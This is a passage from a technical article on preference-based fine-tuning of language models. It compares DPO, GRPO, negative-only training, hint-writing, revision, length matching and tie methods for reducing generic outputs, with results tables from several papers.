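| 16 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 74.7 | 33.9 | 7.9 |
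| 32 | 28.0 | 31.6 | 81.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 |
| 64 | 33.5 | 28.6 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 9.7 |

Groups of 32 gave the best filtered result. At 64, the answers were furthest from the defaults and closest to each other, much like the four responses at 5 in the earlier number-line example. The confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, so the fluctuations in quality may be partly due to chance. Deviation, however, rises and diversity falls with every increase in group size.

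Albalak and colleagues attribute this to the "creative paradox", in which rewarding a successful answer makes it more likely to recur, so it is no longer new. A more mundane explanation is that distance from a fixed set of defaults doesn't measure repetition, as with the nightly bedtime story, so only $D_i$ discourages it. Refreshing the stored set during training would help distinguish the two explanations.

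### Training a model to write hints

Albalak and colleagues' own method, creative priming, leaves the answering model unchanged. A second copy of Qwen3-8B reads the prompt and writes a short hint, and the answering model receives the prompt and the hint together. GRPO trains only the hint writer. For each prompt, the hint writer produces eight hints, and the answering model responds eight times to each. A hint earns reward if the responses are good, varied and far from the stored defaults. The reward also includes factors for whether the hints are clear, differ from each other and suit the prompt.

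This largely avoids the conflict derived above, because the KL penalty and the deviation term no longer act on the same probabilities. The KL penalty keeps the hint writer close to its own starting point, while the deviation term applies to the other model's answers.

| Hint writer | Quality | Diversity | Distinct answers | Distinct after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.7 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
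| Trained without deviation | 88.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 16.1 |
| Trained with deviation | 85.7 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

The best version keeps 22.8 distinct answers after filtering, against 16.4 for DARLING and 15.3 for diversified GRPO with groups of 32. Some of the advantage comes from the set-up, since each of the 64 answers follows a different hint while the other methods answer the same prompt 64 times. Untrained hints raised diversity from 12.3 to 20.6. But most of the gain after filtering comes from training, and the deviation term improved both filtered variety and distinct answers without the ten-point loss in quality that it caused in diversified GRPO.

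The hints also worked on models that weren't used in the training. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5 out of 64, and quality from 90.2 to 94.3.

Hints require a second generation, and the answering model can fail to follow them. One hint for a dad joke called for an anecdote about a specific person and an obscure word, but the model replied with one of its default jokes, about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field. Hints also leave the answering model unchanged, so its default returns once the hints stop.

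### Penalising only wrong answers

All of these rewards make some responses more likely and others less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make the wrong answers less likely. They call this negative sample reinforcement. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

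| Training on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

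Training on correct answers alone improved the model's accuracy on the first attempt but left it with fewer ways to solve hard problems. Training on wrong answers alone did nearly as well on the first attempt and kept the base model's success rate over many attempts. The spread of the model's next-token probabilities also stayed close to the base model's. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

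Part of the mechanism carries over to generic answers. The negatives are on-policy, so training can penalise a response only after the model writes it. In the four-reply model, this makes the average push on a reply proportional to $p(1-p)$. The push is 0.21 when the generic note has a probability of 0.70, and 0.02 when that probability has fallen to 0.02. With a fixed dataset, the push at that point would be 0.98. We therefore shouldn't expect negative-only training on a fixed set of default answers to behave as well as Zhu and colleagues' method did.

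Penalising wrong answers works in mathematics mainly because it moves probability to other answers that are already plausible under the model, and these often include the right one. The base model solved 63% of the MATH problems at the first attempt and 97% within 256 attempts. This advantage doesn't carry over to generic responses, because penalising a generic thank-you note mostly raises the probability of the next most likely note, which tends to be generic too.

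The stopping point also differs. Once a model solves a problem every time, it produces no more negative examples for that problem. Some answer is always the most common, so a penalty on common answers could continue indefinitely. A penalty on closeness to a stored set of responses ends once the model has moved far enough away, but the model may have a new default by then.

Zhu and colleagues also see it as an advantage that the updates barely affect near-certain tokens, because this protects grammar and basic knowledge. But it protects stock wording too, such as "care" in the generic note to Ruth.

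Finally, the method preserved variety that the base model still had. An assistant that answers every request for a book with *To Kill a Mockingbird* has little variety to preserve, and no result here shows that negative examples alone would restore it.

### Squeezing during reinforcement learning

On-policy sampling makes unlikely negatives rare, but it doesn't exclude them. When the policy does write an improbable bad answer, penalising it causes squeezing.

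*SPS* argues that this limits what GRPO can discover. The paper trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math and tested them on five sets of olympiad-level problems with 128 attempts each. Averaged over the five sets, GRPO lowered the smaller model's success from 40% to 36–37%, depending on the amount of training data, and raised the larger model's from 35% to 47–51%. The paper suggests that the smaller model may have started with a more peaked distribution, which would make squeezing worse, but does not measure this separately.

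Their remedy alternates GRPO with phases in which the model imitates a few of its own earlier answers, preferably improbable ones. This brought the smaller model to between 42% and 45%. For the larger model, it beat GRPO with two of the three amounts of data and did worse with the third, so the paper's description of the gains as consistent is too strong. The imitation phases last only four steps, at a thousandth of the learning rate used for GRPO, so it is surprising that they would have much effect.

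A reward that multiplies distance by quality can produce this kind of negative. In this section's first table, the garbled note has an advantage of −1.13 and the stock note only −0.66, so training penalises the garbled note more. If the policy rarely generates such notes, penalising one makes the stock note more likely. A developer could reduce this effect by giving less weight to negatives that are already improbable under the policy, as some of the modified DPO losses do.

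## Which difference between chosen and rejected the model learns

A developer who pairs a friend's note with a model's default one may want to teach only specificity, but the two notes also differ in other ways. For example, the model's note to Ruth might have a bold heading, run to 90 words and say that her kindness "means the world", while the friend's note is 26 words of plain text about a fence. A policy that learned only to write less, or to drop the heading, would lower the DPO loss on this pair without becoming more specific.

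Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well one feature predicts which response wins. It applies when one source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen responses and $p_r$ of the rejected ones, ranking pairs by that feature alone, with a coin toss for ties, is right in this share of cases:

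$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|p_c - p_r\big|$$

The shares in the next table are invented. The last column gives the lowest DPO loss a policy could reach if its preferences depended only on that feature. The loss before training is 0.69.

| Feature | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs ranked correctly | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detail that fits only this favour | 80% | 10% | 85% | 0.27 |
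| Fewer than 50 words | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0.08 |
| No bold heading | 70% | 20% | 75% | 0.46 |
| No "means the world" | 95% | 30% | 82.5% | 0.29 |

Learning the length difference lowers the loss the most, although the developer wanted to teach specificity. It can also limit how much the model learns from the other differences, because DPO gives a pair less weight in the gradient as its margin $m$ grows. Once length alone has brought $\beta m$ to 3, every other difference in that pair gets only about a tenth of its original weight.

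More pairs from the same two sources don't stop the model from relying on differences between the sources. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that this reliance comes from the distribution of the data, so it persists even with unlimited data. Averages can also hide these differences. Suppose the chosen source uses lists in 80% of how-to answers and 20% of letters, and the rejected source does the reverse. If the data has equal numbers of how-to answers and letters, lists predict nothing overall, but within each type of request, the presence or absence of a list correctly predicts which response was chosen 80% of the time.

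Curci and colleagues recommend drawing both chosen and rejected responses from a pool of models, so that any one model's habits appear in both. This is difficult with a negative anchor, because the rejected response is always the default one.

### How much the rejected response adds

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the chosen responses matter more than the rejected ones. Its theory starts from the ideal solution given earlier for SPIN, which depends on the ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one. For responses that are rare in the chosen distribution, this ratio is usually small whatever the rejected distribution is, so making the rejected responses worse changes little.

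The paper also considers pairing fixed chosen responses with rejected responses freshly sampled from the policy. It shows that for small $\beta$, DPO then comes close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a KL penalty. This is because rejection has no net effect on average, as the four-reply model shows. The policy writes the generic reply G 70% of the time, and rejecting it lowers its logit by 0.30. The other 30% of the time, rejecting another reply raises G's logit by 0.70. These changes each average 0.21 in size, so they cancel, as they do for every other reply.

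This cancellation happens only if every sample is used as a negative. If the developer rejects only the two stock notes, G and A, in proportion to how often they appear, the logits of G and A fall by 0.08 and 0.02 on average, while the logits of B and T rise by 0.08 and 0.02. Deciding which samples are generic therefore adds information that the chosen responses don't supply.

In the paper's experiments, a reward model sorted the responses to each prompt into five levels of quality, and Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, was then trained on pairs of them. Scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a conversation test judged by a model. With prompts from UltraFeedback, training on pairs of the best and worst responses raised the model's score from 12.7 to 36.5.

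| Quality of the response that varies | Best response chosen, rejected varies | Worst response rejected, chosen varies |
|---|---|---|
| High | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Low | 34.5 | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen responses moved the score by up to 10.7 points, compared with at most 2.9 for changing the rejected ones. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, so the paper measured the two effects separately. Better chosen responses with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4. The larger effect of the chosen responses is clearest on this test. School mathematics scores stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% in all of the UltraFeedback runs in this comparison.

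DPO scored 37.6 when the best responses were always chosen and the policy's own samples were rejected, compared with 35.8 for fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The source of the negatives mattered more than their quality. Mixing in 10% on-policy rejected responses raised the score from 34.5 to 39.4, although accuracy at avoiding popular falsehoods fell by about two points.

These tests measure how good an answer is, not how generic it is. A rejected response can matter much more for variety than for quality. For example, Samuel and colleagues found that random pairs from a varied pool added almost no variety.

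### Weak pairs that still teach

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that training on mediocre chosen responses can improve a good model. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when it already writes better than both.

Their simplest experiment counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 per response before training.

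| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards three headings. DPO on the same chosen responses took it far past three, until nearly every word was a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and nothing in the pairs showed how many were enough. Similarly, a developer who chooses notes with one odd detail over notes with none could get a model that fills every line with odd details.

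The effect also appears when chosen and rejected answers differ in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers by Qwen 2.5 3B, a model about as strong as itself, to answers by the 1.5B version. The trained model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relies on much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. So a chosen note might not need to be excellent, as long as it is better than the default in the right respect.

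Chosen responses from the much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less, and widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stopped helping at about 0.55 points on a five-point scale. Training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers over those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was unlearning good answers.

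Both studies started from the same Tülu model, and in both, making the rejected response worse soon stopped helping. Their results differ on the chosen response, where Geng and colleagues saw little further gain from improving it once it matched the student's level. This difference may partly come from the tests, since one result is an average over many skills and the other is strongest on conversation.

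Curci and colleagues then tried the recipe on six other models, using Qwen3-4B's answers as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Three of the models got worse, and the other three stayed level or improved much less than they did with the original data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models. On a seventh model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of generators lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

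They attribute the loss to the generators' habits. The original data also had a judge, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of the generators from that of the judge, but adding more generators without a judge recovered part of the loss for most models. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of the OLMo 2 preference data using a single pair of different generators on a larger OLMo model, so the recipe seems sensitive to the choice of model and generators. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes combining the two kinds of data and reports that their gains were complementary.

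### Revising the model's own answer

Another way to limit the differences is to edit the model's answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR). The model being trained writes an answer, which becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves the answer's clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response.

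They also wanted a loss that fits the relation between the model and its data. If the chosen responses are better than what the model writes, their probability should rise. If they are worse, it should fall, though by less than that of the rejected ones. Anchored preference optimization (APO) has a version for each case. With $r_w = \beta\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\Delta(y_l)$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

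The next table shows both losses for the three outcomes that had the same DPO loss in the section on likelihood displacement. Lower is better, and both are 0 before training.

| Outcome | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Both rise | −0.30 | +0.04 |
| Both fall | −0.29 | −0.53 |

APO-zero suits a developer who prefers a good human note to a generic one. Training with it can still make both responses less likely, but its direct effect on the chosen response is always to make it more likely.

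D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo served as the reviser, the judge and the stronger writer. The figures are changes in points, averaged over 18 epochs, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

| Chosen over rejected | SFT on chosen | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the model's answer (CLAIR) | −1.6 | −1.7 | +2.9 | −5.2 |
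| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the model's answer | +0.5 | −6.9 | −2.7 | −12.5 |
| Better over worse of the model's two answers | −0.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Better over worse of two other models' answers | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The second row is the closest to ordinary practice with negative anchors, because a better writer's text is always chosen over the model's default. Fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers helped slightly, but also using the default answers as negatives left the model clearly worse than it was before training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute the damage to differences between the answers that were unrelated to quality.

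The headline gain of 7.65 points for CLAIR with APO-zero is less certain, because it comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by score on the same test. On a later version of the test, the average gain was 4.4 points, and plain DPO on the CLAIR pairs also gained 2.8. DPO on the GPT-4 Turbo pairs still lowered the score by 4.4 points. On AlpacaEval 2, however, fine-tuning on GPT-4 Turbo's answers gained more than CLAIR with APO-zero (7.0 points against 5.1).

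The revisions weren't especially small either. A revision and its original shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate answers by the same model and 24% for the GPT-4 Turbo pairs. Keeping the model's own habits in both the chosen and rejected responses may therefore matter as much as making few changes. Revision has a drawback for generic writing, since a reviser that keeps a story's outline also keeps any generic plot. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues leave open how large a revision should be.

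### Matching the lengths

Selecting pairs can introduce a difference in length even when both responses come from one model. *Diverse, not Short* has a model write a five-sentence story, then redraft it to be less repetitive. The first story is rejected and the redraft is chosen. Across 200,000 such pairs, the redraft was only 0.7 words shorter on average. In 3,000 pairs selected with DivPO, which favours rare responses, the chosen stories were 50 words shorter than the rejected ones.

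The cause was the diversity measure, an entropy score that tends to be higher for short texts. A score based on total log-probability has the opposite bias. A developer could therefore unintentionally train a model to write longer or shorter responses, depending on how the program defines "rare".

The remedy was to keep only pairs whose lengths differ by at most five words. The redraft also had to score higher on both diversity and quality, and its quality had to be at least the median for first drafts. The next table shows how many different values Llama-3.1-8B used in 100 invented personas.

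| Training | First names | Cities | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 33 | 41 |
| DivPO | 61 | 31 | 39 |
| Matched lengths | 69 | 42 | 49 |

With 100 samples per model, differences of a few values could be due to chance. The benefit was also less consistent on OLMo-2-7B, where the number of cities fell from 31 to 27. The trained models still wrote longer stories than before, even though the chosen and rejected stories in each pair were matched in length. The researchers suspect that too many of the selected pairs contained long stories, which matching within pairs can't correct.

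Matching chosen and rejected responses only on average is an even weaker control. *More is Less* (2025) studied safety training that used a stronger model's answers as chosen and the student's own as rejected. The training left the student vulnerable to harmful requests, and neither making the average lengths similar nor keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores fixed this. Some other difference between the two models' answers presumably remained.

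### Negatives that fail on one trait

An obviously dull negative makes these problems worse. If a developer instructs a model to write the blandest possible note, the result may be longer, vaguer, more formal and full of stock phrases at once. The policy can then rank the pair correctly by avoiding only the most conspicuous of these faults, and learn little else. *Icon²* (2025) warns that using different system prompts for the chosen and rejected responses can leave such surface traces even when the prompts are absent from the training data.

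The alternative is a negative that fails in only one respect. For the friend's note to Ruth, it might read:

> Ruth, Biscuit came home happy and has been in a good mood ever since. Thank you. I owe you a favour, whenever you need one.

This negative has the same opening, layout and tone as the friend's note and is one word longer, but it would suit almost any pet. A second negative could keep the mention of the fence but add stock enthusiasm, and a third could include a detail the user never supplied.

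In *Dual Optimal*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called PersonaKnob this way. It covers four traits: resisting flattery, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Each prompt has one reference answer and a separate negative for each trait that the prompt calls for. Each negative should be worse than the reference on the trait it targets and no better on the others, and four graduate students checked this. The program picks one of three commercial models at random for each stage of writing, so no single model's habits should distinguish the negatives from the references.

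Overall, the reference and rejected answers have similar ranges of length. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can't learn length as a shortcut, but this conclusion requires the two answers in each pair to be similar in length.

Clean negatives didn't guarantee balanced learning. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct results below, several judge models scored the answers, and the scores are corrected for how strict each judge was. Higher scores are better.

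| Training | Resisting flattery | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.8 | −2.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| DPO, averaged over the negatives | −4.8 | −6.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Lag-DPO | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Plain DPO improved creativity but worsened the first two traits. Lag-DPO tracks the loss for each trait separately and gives a trait more weight while its loss exceeds 0.5. In a test on Qwen3-4B, raising that limit to 0.8 made trustworthiness collapse again. This makes sense because the DPO loss starts at 0.69, so the extra weight would rarely apply. The comparison doesn't show how much single-trait negatives improve on ordinary ones, because all the DPO methods in it used the same negatives.

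Negatives this similar to the chosen response also bring back the risk of likelihood displacement, and filtering out the most similar pairs would remove many of these negatives. Using the same plan for both responses, as Zhu did, removes one unwanted difference but also makes the responses more alike.

Moya and colleagues keep the original pairs and add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in an unwanted feature. A developer might pair the friend's note with a longer version that is just as specific, and mark each as chosen half the time. The average loss on such a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the policy's implicit reward is the same for both notes. If the reward is 2 higher for the short note, the average loss is 1.13, and training pushes the difference back towards zero.

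A tie has no effect if the policy is already indifferent between the two responses, so the method selects the ties with the largest margins. In tests that included language models, this reduced reliance on unwanted features about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. The theory assumes that a response's good and unwanted features are separable. That is doubtful for prose, since lengthening a terse joke may make it less funny.

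### The idea or the exact words

Even when a pair differs only in the intended trait, its responses show that difference through particular words, and the policy may learn those words instead of the trait. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring responses. An explicit reward model computes a score from the hidden state at the end of a response, while an implicit one uses $\beta\Delta(y)$, the quantity that DPO trains.

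In one experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases with the same meanings, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models only 2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer disagreement when the responses were reworded.

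The softmax helps explain this, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of alternatives that could have taken its place, and a paraphrase of the chosen response often uses those alternatives. Likewise, rejecting a phrase can make its paraphrases more probable, as rejecting G raised the probability of A in the four-reply model.

The experiment is an extreme case because it reused eight short responses across all its prompts. Ren and Sutherland, who trained on 5,000 varied pairs, found that paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability along with the originals. In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on UltraFeedback and then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the test responses. The explicit models again did better, but the results came nowhere near the earlier reversal. On mathematics and code tests, the implicit models did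 as well or better.

A developer who collects negatives for DPO should therefore include the same generic idea in many wordings, and test the trained model on wordings absent from the training data. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model may be less sensitive to wording, because the reward model scores a response from its hidden state, which tends to capture meaning as well as exact wording.
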